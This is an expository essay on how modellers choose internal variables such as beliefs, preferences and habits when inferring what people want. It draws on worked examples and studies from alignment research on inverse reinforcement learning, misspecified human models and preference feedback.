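# Choosing the internal variables for a model of a person's beliefs and preferences

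## What is an internal variable, and why does a model of a person need one?

A human model is a description of a person that someone uses to predict or interpret them, and it includes quantities that represent the person's mental states. Economists and robot designers build human models, and so does anyone guessing at a friend's mood. The builder has to decide which quantities to include, such as a belief about the weather, a taste for coffee, a habit or a mood. Two builders can choose different quantities, fit the same evidence equally well, and reach different conclusions about what the person wants. How to choose the quantities is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, and older versions of it exist in philosophy, psychology and causal modelling.

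Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives an example in *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019). A guard looks through the glass of a greenhouse and thinks that someone is in there. The external variable, x, is a fact about the greenhouse, with the value 1 if someone is inside and 0 if nobody is. The internal variable, X, is a separate quantity located in the guard, his judgement of whether someone is inside. On most nights the two are equal, but a mannequin can make X equal 1 while x equals 0, and an intruder disguised as a table can make X equal 0 while x equals 1. What the guard does next depends on X, so he raises the alarm over the mannequin and walks past the disguised intruder.

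When somebody models the guard, there is also the variable that the modeller writes down. Suppose a security consultant sees the guard start to run on a camera and writes "b = 1", meaning that the guard believes there is an intruder. The variable b is meant to stand for X. Its value could be wrong, since the guard may be running to answer a phone in the hut. There could also be a more basic error, if nothing in the guard behaves as b does.

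Economists' models of shoppers place a "utility function" between the facts about a shopper and the shopper's purchases. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that calling this quantity a utility function does not make it one, and that the shopper may not even have preferences that a utility function could represent. In his example, people want cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no variable for temperature. When fitted to sales records, the model may attribute the craving to another factor that was correlated with the weather, or it may estimate that shoppers are more indifferent between drinks than they are. Its sales predictions can still be good, at least on days like the ones in the records.

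### Beliefs, preferences and policies

Statisticians call a quantity like b a latent variable, meaning that the modeller infers it from observations rather than observing it directly. A belief is a latent variable that represents how the person thinks the world is. A preference is one that represents how they rank the ways the world could be, or the things they could do. A person's policy maps every situation, including those they will never meet, to the actions they would take.

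Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put some of this into symbols. Let S be the set of situations and A the set of actions. A policy is a function π from S to A. A reward function R represents the person's preferences by assigning each pair of a situation and an action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person when p(R) = π, meaning that this planner with this reward function would do exactly what the person does. Many very different pairs are compatible, and the paper's main result is that a preference for simpler pairs does not single out the right one. Beliefs have no separate symbol, so if the guard mistakes a mannequin for a burglar, the error is part of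 p, along with every other defect of his planning.

Other modellers draw the lines elsewhere. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe software that answers questions about what characters in short stories and videos think or want. Its models can give separate variables to what the character observes (o), believes (b) and aims at (g), alongside the visible state of the world (s) and the visible action (a). The software then reasons backwards from the action with Bayes' rule. For a single moment, and leaving out what the character believed beforehand, the calculation is

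P(b | s, a) ∝ Σ P(a | b, g) · P(b | o) · P(o | s) · P(g),

with the sum running over all the observations and goals the software considers. In words: a belief is probable if the character could well have formed it from what there was to see, and if someone with that belief and a likely goal would have acted this way.

In one story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. A first model, containing only the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, gives a probability of 0.50 that she believes the roses are fresh, because nothing in it indicates whether she noticed the damage. When the software adds her action and her goal, the probability rises to 0.97, because a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet does not make it from flowers she believes are ruined.

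The software made that addition itself. It scores each model by the certainty of its answer (negative entropy, where entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty) minus 0.02 for every latent variable. Kavya's first model scores −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733 and the second scores −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195, so the software chooses the second. Across five sets of test questions, the full program got 80.9% right, compared with 76.9% for a version that had to keep its first choice of variables.

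So the choice of variables affects the answers even in small scripted puzzles. The scoring rule is a weak guide to the right choice, though, because a confident wrong answer scores as well as a confident right one. The program also picks from a short list of variables (goal, belief, observation, and another for reasoning about other people's minds), which Zhang and his co-workers took from earlier models of decision-making. And the test questions were written with their answers, which are not available for real people.

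### Three levels of access

What a modeller can infer depends on how much of the agent they can see. In August 2020, Armstrong distinguished three levels of access, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose a small robot leaves the house every morning with a light sensor pointed at the sky.

An investigator with black-box access knows only what the robot does, though they may know it completely. The robot's whole policy is to take an umbrella on grey mornings and go without one on clear mornings.

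White-box access lets the investigator open the casing as well. The casing contains two memory cells. The sensor sets cell A to 1 on grey mornings and to 0 on clear ones. Cell B always holds 1. The arm picks up the umbrella when both cells hold 1. The investigator could not have learned this from the table of behaviour, because a robot with no cells and a wire running straight from sensor to arm would behave identically.

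With labelled access, which Armstrong called "structured white-box", the investigator also knows what the parts mean. The designer might label the robot's parts "A: belief that it will rain" and "B: preference for staying dry". But the wiring is equally consistent with "A: desire to carry an umbrella today" and "B: belief that there is an umbrella in the stand", in which case the robot has no preference for staying dry. Since A flips with the weather, an investigator could reject the second set of labels by assuming that preferences change slowly and beliefs quickly. That would be a structural assumption, a premise about what beliefs and preferences are like that the investigator puts into the model rather than deduces from observation. When the premise concerns values or rationality, Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption.

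People see each other's behaviour and almost nothing of the mechanism that produces it, but they already have labels for one another's inner states. When someone freezes on a stage, onlookers see that person as frightened, and few of them feel that they have inferred it.

### The problem

Given a person's behaviour, or even the whole mechanism inside them, which quantities should be called their beliefs and preferences?

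The modeller has to choose some quantities and then label them. Even for the umbrella robot, the first step offers many options. Its two cells each hold 0 or 1, so they have four joint states in principle, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to sort those states into "yes" and "no". Each way is a variable, such as "A holds 1" or "exactly one cell holds 1". Ten cells have 1,024 joint states, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ variables, a number with 309 digits. A brain has far more than ten parts, and almost none of the variables definable over it are worth naming.

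"Anna feels hot" is a natural variable, by the standard of having a causal role of its own. Warm rooms, fevers and climbing stairs can make her feel hot at any hour, and at any hour the feeling leads her to take off her jumper. "Anna feels hot before noon or hungry after noon" is also true or false at every moment of the day, and it also predicts something. When it is true, Anna is likely to open a window in the morning or the fridge in the afternoon. But this variable is gerrymandered, because only its definition connects its two parts. Its causes and effects all change at noon, although nothing in Anna changes then. A helper who learned in the mornings that a fan ends the condition would wrongly expect a fan to end it in the afternoon, when Anna is hungry.

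Armstrong's *Finding the variables* (4 March 2019) uses the feeling of heat to suggest how to start defining an internal variable. Researchers could ask someone "are you feeling hot?" and see which parts of the brain the question activates, and which parts correlate with the answer "yes". The answer is only evidence for the feeling, so the definition should also draw on everything else that people know about feeling hot.

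Other cases are less clear. An untrained person asked to estimate the temperature will give a number, adjusting for a fever or for having just come in from the cold. Armstrong was unsure whether that number is a standing variable in the brain or something the person constructs in response to the question. He found it even harder to classify an accurate gut sense of who is trustworthy when the person rarely consults it. That sense might be an internal variable itself, or just one input to the person's less accurate conscious judgement of trustworthiness.

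It is also possible that no part of the mechanism is a preference. An observer might compute "what Anna wants" from many parts of her at once, using a rule that Anna's brain never runs, much as a country's average age is computed from all its citizens and isn't stored in any of them. The term "internal variable" covers this case, because it includes quantities that a modeller assigns to a person as well as quantities located inside them. But an investigator who looked inside the mechanism for a preference might not find one.

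### Where the question came from

Armstrong came to the problem through an older dispute between the computer scientist John McCarthy and the philosopher John Searle over whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, a post of September 2018, he proposed treating such disputes as matters of measurement. An internal variable X is a symbol for an external variable x, within some set of environments, if knowing X lets one predict x well in those environments. The proposal took X as given. At the end of the post, Armstrong asked how to find the variables when one has only the agent's algorithm, or only the agent, and promised a sequel. The sequel, *Finding the variables*, appeared nearly six months later, on the same day as the greenhouse example, and is still the most direct statement of the problem. His post on the levels of access followed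 in August 2020.

Three months later, on 18 November 2020, John Wentworth published *The Pointers Problem*. Armstrong had asked which of the contents of a person's head to call beliefs or preferences, whereas Wentworth started from a person who already has values and asked what the inputs to those values are. He answered that they are mostly latent variables in the person's own model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which the person has to infer from what they see and hear.

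### What a helper has to know

A formal statement of a person's preferences has to specify what they are preferences over. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function V(o) over outcomes, where an outcome is a set of possible worlds, such as all the worlds in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome. An AI system is supposed to infer V from the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's R similarly needs a list of situations and actions. If the list treats two situations as one, no choice of numbers for R can express the person's preference between them. According to Wentworth, trying to learn someone's values without any notion of the variables they apply to is like trying to imitate a text-search program without ever having access to text.

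Many current systems are trained on human feedback, which usually means asking people which of two behaviours they prefer and estimating a reward function from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that any such method assumes some model of how people arrive at their preferences, whether or not its designer states it. In tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, an inaccurate model can lead to a bad estimate of what people want.

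The guard example shows how much the choice of variables can matter. Suppose an assistant correctly infers that the guard wants there to be no intruder. If it records this as a preference about X, the guard's own judgement, it can satisfy him by painting over the glass. If it records a preference about x, whether there actually is an intruder, it has to keep people out of the greenhouse. Wentworth thinks people nearly always mean the second kind of preference. For example, they want others to be happy, not just to look happy to them. On an ordinary night, when X and x agree, the guard behaves the same way on either reading.

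## How does the choice of variables change what a person seems to want?

Every morning Clara walks past café A, near her flat, and buys her coffee at café B, further on. A modeller wants to know which café she prefers. Before watching her, he gives each café a probability of 0.5 of being the one she prefers, and he assumes that on any given morning a person goes to their preferred café with probability 0.9. (These numbers are invented.)

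Suppose that her preference is the only internal variable in his human model. After one visit to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(prefers B | one visit) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

A second visit raises this to 0.99 and a third to 0.999.

The modeller now adds a second variable, whether Clara believes that A is closed. She might believe this because its shutters were down the week she moved in. He gives the belief a probability of 0.4, whatever her tastes, and assumes that it lasts. Someone who believes A is closed goes to B with probability 0.9 even if they prefer A. If Clara prefers A, the probability of seeing her at B is therefore 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. After one visit to B, the probability that she prefers B is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.42) = 0.68.

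Further visits barely help. After n visits to B in a row, the probability that she prefers B is

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.6 × 0.1ⁿ).

The last term covers the case where Clara prefers A, knows that it is open and ends up at B every time by accident. It soon becomes negligible. The other terms shrink at the same rate as each other, so the answer levels off at 1/1.4, or about 0.71, however many identical visits there are.

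A third variable lowers the ceiling again. Clara may also have a lasting habit of going to B, with a prior of 0.5 and the same 0.9 chance that it takes her there. The chance that she has the belief, the habit or both is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the ceiling is 1/1.7.

| Internal variables in the model | After one visit | After two | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Preference, belief | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
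| Preference, belief, habit | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

After a long run of visits, all three models predict that Clara will be at B tomorrow with probability 0.9. The modeller can't choose between them by checking his forecasts, although they differ a great deal about what she wants. (Armstrong and Mindermann's result is more general, since with a suitable planner any behaviour fits any reward function.)

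He can tell her that A is open, and he will learn more from her choice the next morning than from any number of mornings without telling her. Take the model with the belief but no habit, after enough visits for the probability that she prefers B to reach its ceiling of 0.9, and assume that she believes him. If she still goes to B, that probability rises to (1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.96. If she switches to A, it falls to 0.22.

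The intervention has to affect the right variable, though. If the model also includes habit, telling her about A and seeing her at B again gives a probability of only 0.66 that she prefers B, because a person who goes to B out of habit will probably keep going. The modeller would also need to disrupt the habit, for instance by watching her in a town where she has never visited either café's branch. If she chose B there, knowing that both were open, the probability would rise to 0.93. An intervention can make up for a missing variable where more data of the same kind can't, but only if somebody suspects the variable first. The modeller who began with preference alone had no reason to bring up opening hours, because he had already reached 0.999 after three days.

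### False beliefs and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a program that does this kind of calculation with more variables. The program describes an agent by its utility from each restaurant, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, the amount of random error in its choices, and the way it discounts the future.

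The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and the delay in days, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts for $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23), so it plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 comes. A "Sophisticated" agent foresees these changes of mind and plans around them, while a "Naive" agent doesn't foresee them.

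In one example map, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop just before she gets there, and goes in. Naivety explains her route, because from a distance she preferred the café and didn't foresee that she would prefer the doughnuts up close. A plain liking for doughnuts doesn't explain it, since another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

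If Beth's detour also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop had closed. The program's conclusions about her beliefs and her tastes then depend on each other. Assuming she was confident that the shop was open, her walk is most probable if she likes noodles a lot. The walk is no evidence about her taste for noodles if she didn't think the shop was open.

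The clearest result involves an agent who chose doughnuts on two walks and took the long way to the vegetarian café on a third. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the vegetarian café. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that the agent prefers doughnuts and treated the third walk as random error.

Evans and colleagues then gave similar puzzles to people. In the first experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had already seen it go to the vegetarian café twice. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the walks. In the second, 71 participants were given no such background and wrote their own explanations, which mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. So people also explained the same walk differently when the available variables changed.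 In the third, 50 participants saw the three walks, and 54% said that the agent preferred the vegetarian café. That is close to the program's 0.59, but with 50 yes-or-no answers the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the result is also consistent with an even split.

Agreement with people is a limited test because it shows only that the program reasons as people do about what strangers choose for lunch. The paper lists finding a better standard as a priority for later work. The program also assumes that the agent's undiscounted utility is the preference and that the pull of nearby doughnuts is a bias. Someone who thinks a person's preferences include what they want at the counter would put that pull into the reward function and draw the opposite conclusion from the three walks.

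### What the person leaves out

Clara's modeller went wrong by leaving something out of his model of her. People also leave things out of their own models of the situation they are in. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the simplified picture that a person plans with a construal, and they propose a rule for which construal a sensible person with limited attention would pick. A construal c is a set of cause-and-effect relationships, and its value is

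U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan the person makes using c, U is how well that plan turns out in the real situation, and |c| is the number of relationships the person has to keep in mind. Someone who plans to drag a coffee table across the room and leaves the sofa out of the picture has an easier problem to solve, and then backs into the sofa.

The experiments used mazes on a screen. Each step subtracted one point, as did each obstacle in the construal, so an obstacle was worth thinking about, roughly, only if ignoring it would waste more than one step. With seven obstacles, there are 2⁷ = 128 possible construals. The researchers calculated the value of each and used these values to calculate the probability that a person would have a given obstacle in mind.

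In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes each and rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the rule picked out. Since such reports may be unreliable, the researchers designed further mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but mattered for choosing it. The obstacles disappeared once a person started to move, and 78 people later had to say which of two places had held an obstacle. They remembered the obstacles that the rule picked out better than the others.

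The rule helped to predict what the planners remembered even after the analysis accounted for what people remember from just looking at the patterns or following a route. To measure this, the researchers had 88 other people view the same patterns without planning, and 80 follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an earlier participant had taken. They also compared the rule with ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. On all nine of their measures, removing the construal predictor worsened the fit the most or second most.

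This is fairly good evidence for an internal variable, because the researchers registered their predictions in advance and several different measures agreed. It doesn't explain how people find their construals, since nobody supposes that they try out 128 of them. Also, in these experiments everyone knew that the participants wanted to reach the goal.

When the goal is unknown, an overlooked construal can look like a preference. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine a person who loves the bakery in a closed courtyard and doesn't know that she can reach it through an unlocked building. She goes to a fast-food place, and an observer concludes that she likes fast food. The standard way to work out a reward function R from a path ζ, called inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that she planned with the true map T. Rane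 and her co-workers infer the map in her head, T̃, at the same time:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

The test used grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blocks, some of which had pale "notches" that a walker could pass through. It simulated four walkers, one for each combination of favourite goal and understanding of notches, on three grids each. The hardest preference to infer was that of the walker that preferred pink but didn't understand notches, because it reached pink on only one of its three grids. The reward-only program inferred with high confidence that this walker preferred yellow. The joint program correctly inferred that it preferred pink.

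A hundred people then judged the same walkers. Seventy per cent were right about the difficult one, and 98 or 99 per cent were right about each of the others. Across the four walkers, the joint program's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average answers, against 0.76 for the reward-only program. Correlations over four data points are weak evidence, and the clearest finding is the reward-only program's confident mistake. Participants also read in the instructions that some walkers might not pay attention to notches, and they answered a separate question about whether each walker had realised they could use the notches. So both the people and the joint program had the crucial variable from the start. The study shows how much the variable helps once someone supplies it. In ordinary life, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, a person might or might not have noticed any of countless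 features.

### How large the damage can be

A human model will always be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two theorems on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging. Both measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical.

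The discouraging theorem applies to tasks in which the person can vary their actions continuously, as with a steering wheel. For any assumed human model, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than the tolerance and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet this person's true reward function is far from the inferred one, with a squared error more than half the largest that the range of candidates allows. The proof constructs this person by departing from the assumed model only at the recorded actions. Because the actions are continuous, these departures can be so narrow that they hardly affect the overall distribution, even though they affect every action in the data. Real people are unlikely to depart from the model at precisely the actions a researcher happened to record,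 so Hong and her co-authors don't regard the theorem as fatal.

The paper's encouraging theorem limits the expected squared error in the reward to at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed human policies, so halving the divergence halves this limit. The main condition is that both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes a person prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must never make them switch back. A simple navigation task in the paper violates this condition.

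The bound is more specific for particular biases. If the person is wrong about what their actions will do, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of that mistake times 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much next-step rewards count. The multiplier is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the bound is very loose for people who look far ahead.

In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident agents, small errors in the human model did come with small errors in the inferred reward. Ten people also played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and many of them crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then tried to infer the position of the landing pad the players were aiming for, using human models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation itself. The closer the model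 was to the imitation, the better the inference. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because the unknown preference was a single number and the models improved by mixing in the correct account of how people play, which modellers don't normally have.

When the error is a missing variable, the modeller can also miss a large divergence, as Clara's case shows. Suppose she prefers A but believes it is closed. She goes to B with probability 0.9, while a preference-only model with her true preference filled in predicts 0.1. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76, which is large. Her modeller doesn't notice it because he has filled in the wrong preference, and with that preference his model predicts her behaviour perfectly. The theorem's divergence compares the two policies at the true reward, so a modeller can't calculate it without already knowing what the person wants.

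The conditions of the theorem also fail in her case. She thinks A is closed, so she would behave the same way whichever café she preferred. Because her behaviour doesn't depend on the preference, c is zero and the theorem puts no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues separately assume that the true reward is identifiable and openly set aside the question of whether it is, which is most of the problem when a model leaves out a belief or habit.

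Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, even about small errors. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the error in the reward to stay below a chosen threshold, and conclude that very mild mistakes in the human model can produce very large errors in the reward. This is compatible with Hong's more optimistic result, which depends on an extra condition about how people behave. Whether real people satisfy that condition is an empirical question, and evidence from ten players of one game isn't enough to answer it.

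### What a comparison expresses

Asking people directly might seem to avoid these troubles, but their answers need a human model too. In training on human feedback, where people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual model says that a person adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to pick the larger total:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(sum₁ − sum₂), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people tend to prefer the clip with less regret. A clip's regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. When actions have predictable results, this is V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)], where V is the total reward still obtainable from a position.

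Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. But in the second clip the agent has wasted two steps and must take two more to undo them. Its regret is therefore 4, compared with 0 in the first clip, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) calculates for such a pair. The regret model gives a probability of logistic(4) = 0.98 that the person prefers the first clip. The two models can also predict opposite preferences. A car speeding towards a wall hasn't lost any points yet, while a car that escapes a crash with a scrape has. The summed-reward model therefore predicts a preference for the first car, while the regret model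 predicts a preference for the second.

If people compare clips by regret but a modeller assumes they compare summed reward, the modeller will mistake a step towards the goal for something people enjoy for its own sake, when it was only a good decision. Summed reward also predicts the same answers about two equally long clips when a constant is added to the reward for every step, because both totals change by the same amount. Yet changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 turns a person who wants to reach the goal into one who wants to wander forever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the right best policies. In comparisons they collected from people who had learned the rules of a delivery game, regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did.

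The regret model assumes that the person can recognise good decisions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace the true value of the end position with the value the person expects, which may be mistaken. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the attraction of a clip, on this account, as the reward in it plus the reward the person anticipates afterwards. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people choose this way, a learner can recover their goals whatever those people believe about the future. Under this formula, comparisons might help because two clips that end in the same position have the same anticipated reward, which cancels out and leaves only the difference between the rewards in the clips. Clara's modeller had no such pair of observations.

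Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer, so that the answers would fit the model. Participants learned how points worked in a delivery game and then compared clips. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward next to it, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants who saw numbers to use them, but their answers moved towards whichever model the numbers came from.

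In the second experiment, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and answer by it, with ten people in each group. Both kinds of training again shifted people's answers. Training in regret led to better reward functions than the control group's answers did. Training in summed reward led to worse ones, even though the answers now fitted the assumed model better. When people trained in the delivery game judged clips from an unfamiliar space game, only the training in summed reward carried over, possibly because regret is tiring to calculate. The control group's answers were already fairly close to regret.

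A third experiment, with nine people per group, changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people consider the end point of each clip shifted their answers significantly towards regret, which was not the model the researchers intended. The groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual answers, not people, so the exact significance levels may be unreliable. The displayed numbers and the training had the most consistent effects.

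All this was meant to change how people turned their reward functions into answers without changing the reward functions. In these games the two are easy to tell apart, because the experimenters had set the points and could check what a learner recovered against them. Outside a game, there are usually no known points to check against. If a company trains its annotators to judge by summed reward and their answers then fit a summed-reward model, the fit shows that they followed the training, but not that the sums reflect what they want.

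Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest treating such judgements as survey measurements rather than as observations of stable preferences. They cite studies in which annotators who believed their answers would shape a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it better norms. A model of these annotators would need a variable for what they were trying to teach. Without that variable, a learner would record the lesson as the annotators' own preference.

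## Can a person's behaviour show which variables are right?

Clara's modeller saw only some of her mornings, so he might hope to find out what she wants by watching her in more places. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best case, in which the observer already knows the person's whole policy, and ask whether that policy determines the reward function.

Their argument divides the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R, with p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce π will produce it from some reward function. So complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function, and it rules out only the planners that cannot produce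 that behaviour.

### Three accounts of one man

Felix has only two situations, being hungry and being tired, and two actions, eating and sleeping. He eats when he is hungry and sleeps when he is tired, which is his whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three planner–reward pairs, which they call degenerate, that anyone can build for any policy. For Felix they look like this:

| Planner | Eat when hungry | Sleep when hungry | Eat when tired | Sleep when tired |
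|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns Felix's policy, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

On the indifferent account, Felix wants nothing, and his eating and sleeping are like reflexes. On the greedy account, he wants to do exactly what he does. On the anti-greedy account, he dislikes everything he does and reliably picks the worst option. All three predict his behaviour perfectly, but they would lead a helper to act differently. When Felix is hungry, a helper who accepts the greedy account brings him food, one who accepts the anti-greedy account takes it away, and one who accepts the indifferent account has no reason to do either.

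The greedy account looks right only because Felix is sensible. If he mistook tiredness for hunger and ate when he was tired, the same method would give a reward of 1 to eating when tired. Under this account, people always want whatever they do, so they can never make a mistake.

A helper might try to hedge between the accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, its regret (its shortfall from the best choice) will be at least half the maximum under some reward function. Suppose the helper must either serve Felix a meal or make his bed, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. If it always serves the meal, its regret could be 2, the maximum, because the meal could be worth −1 and the bed 1. Tossing a coin lowers the worst case to an average regret of 1, and no other strategy does better.

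### Why the simplest account does not help

A preference for simple explanations would not exclude the indifferent planner, even though the planner sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something, and the degenerate pairs are very simple by this measure.

One short instruction, "apply p to R", recovers a person's policy π from any pair of planner p and reward function R that fits their behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. A few short instructions also turn the policy into a degenerate pair. "Ignore the reward and return π" defines the indifferent planner. "Give 1 if the action is the one π takes, and 0 otherwise" defines the reward function for the greedy planner, which simply searches for the action with the largest reward. The degenerate pairs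 are therefore almost as short as any pair that fits can be.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to write down and each conversion takes 100 bits. No pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100. A sensible pair also has to specify where the person's wants end and their errors begin, which we can suppose brings its length to 1,010,000 bits. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the indifferent pair starts out at least 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one. More observation can't change this ratio, because both pairs predict everything the person does.

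Choosing the simplest model also doesn't settle whether a person wants something or its opposite. Suppose planner p and reward function R fit the person's behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) also fits, and it is only two minus signs longer. If (p, R) describes a shy woman who wants friends, the reversed pair describes her as wanting solitude but seeking company against her own wishes, and only her shyness helps her get what she wants.

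Theorem 1 and the fit of the three degenerate pairs are proved outright. The claims about simplicity are less secure, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a language used the single character "0" to stand for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest of all. The complexities assigned by any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the languages and has no upper limit.

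Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a "c-reasonable" language as one in which the conversions above, including the change of sign, add at most c bits to the length of a pair. For such languages, they prove that the degenerate pairs come within c bits of the minimum and that reversing the sign changes the length by at most c bits. Their broader claim, that this holds for human policies in any reasonable language, is only semi-formal, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language and c is whatever seems small enough. But ordinary programming languages can express a loop or a minus sign very briefly. A language that made the sensible pair unusually short would need to have built into it the account of human wants and errors that the observer was trying to find.

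The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones, which the paper presents as an informal conjecture. A proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", and anyone with such a definition could use it to pick out the right pair directly. The arguments for the conjecture are about how much a sensible pair has to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of every such effect. What counts as sensible also depends on who is judging, since Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people assess even their own values differently when the order of survey questions changes.

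I find these arguments plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend entirely on them. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its reversed version would be only a few bits longer.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalise the greedy pair, whose reward function must run the whole policy once for every available action, but the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could still treat Felix's eating as a reflex and his sleeping as something he wants. That account divides the complexity between the two parts and is just as arbitrary.

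### Moving the labels

Two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour but differ in ways that seem to matter. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet.

A card player who calls Bob's bet might want money and believe she will win, or she might want Bob and believe she will lose. In the first case, she runs a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, her program estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half, because she is in love with him and wants to flatter him by losing. Her call fits both programs, but someone who could read her program would know which was true. However, this assumes that a variable named "card estimate"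 really is an estimate based on cards, and a brain doesn't have named variables.

In 2020, Armstrong used a diagram to show that, without labels, a mechanism doesn't determine which part is beliefs and which is preferences. Observations flow into two modules, "beliefs" and "preferences", and both send their output to an "action selector". If somebody erases the labels, another person can put them back with "beliefs" and "preferences" swapped, as with the umbrella robot, and the diagram's structure will be the same.

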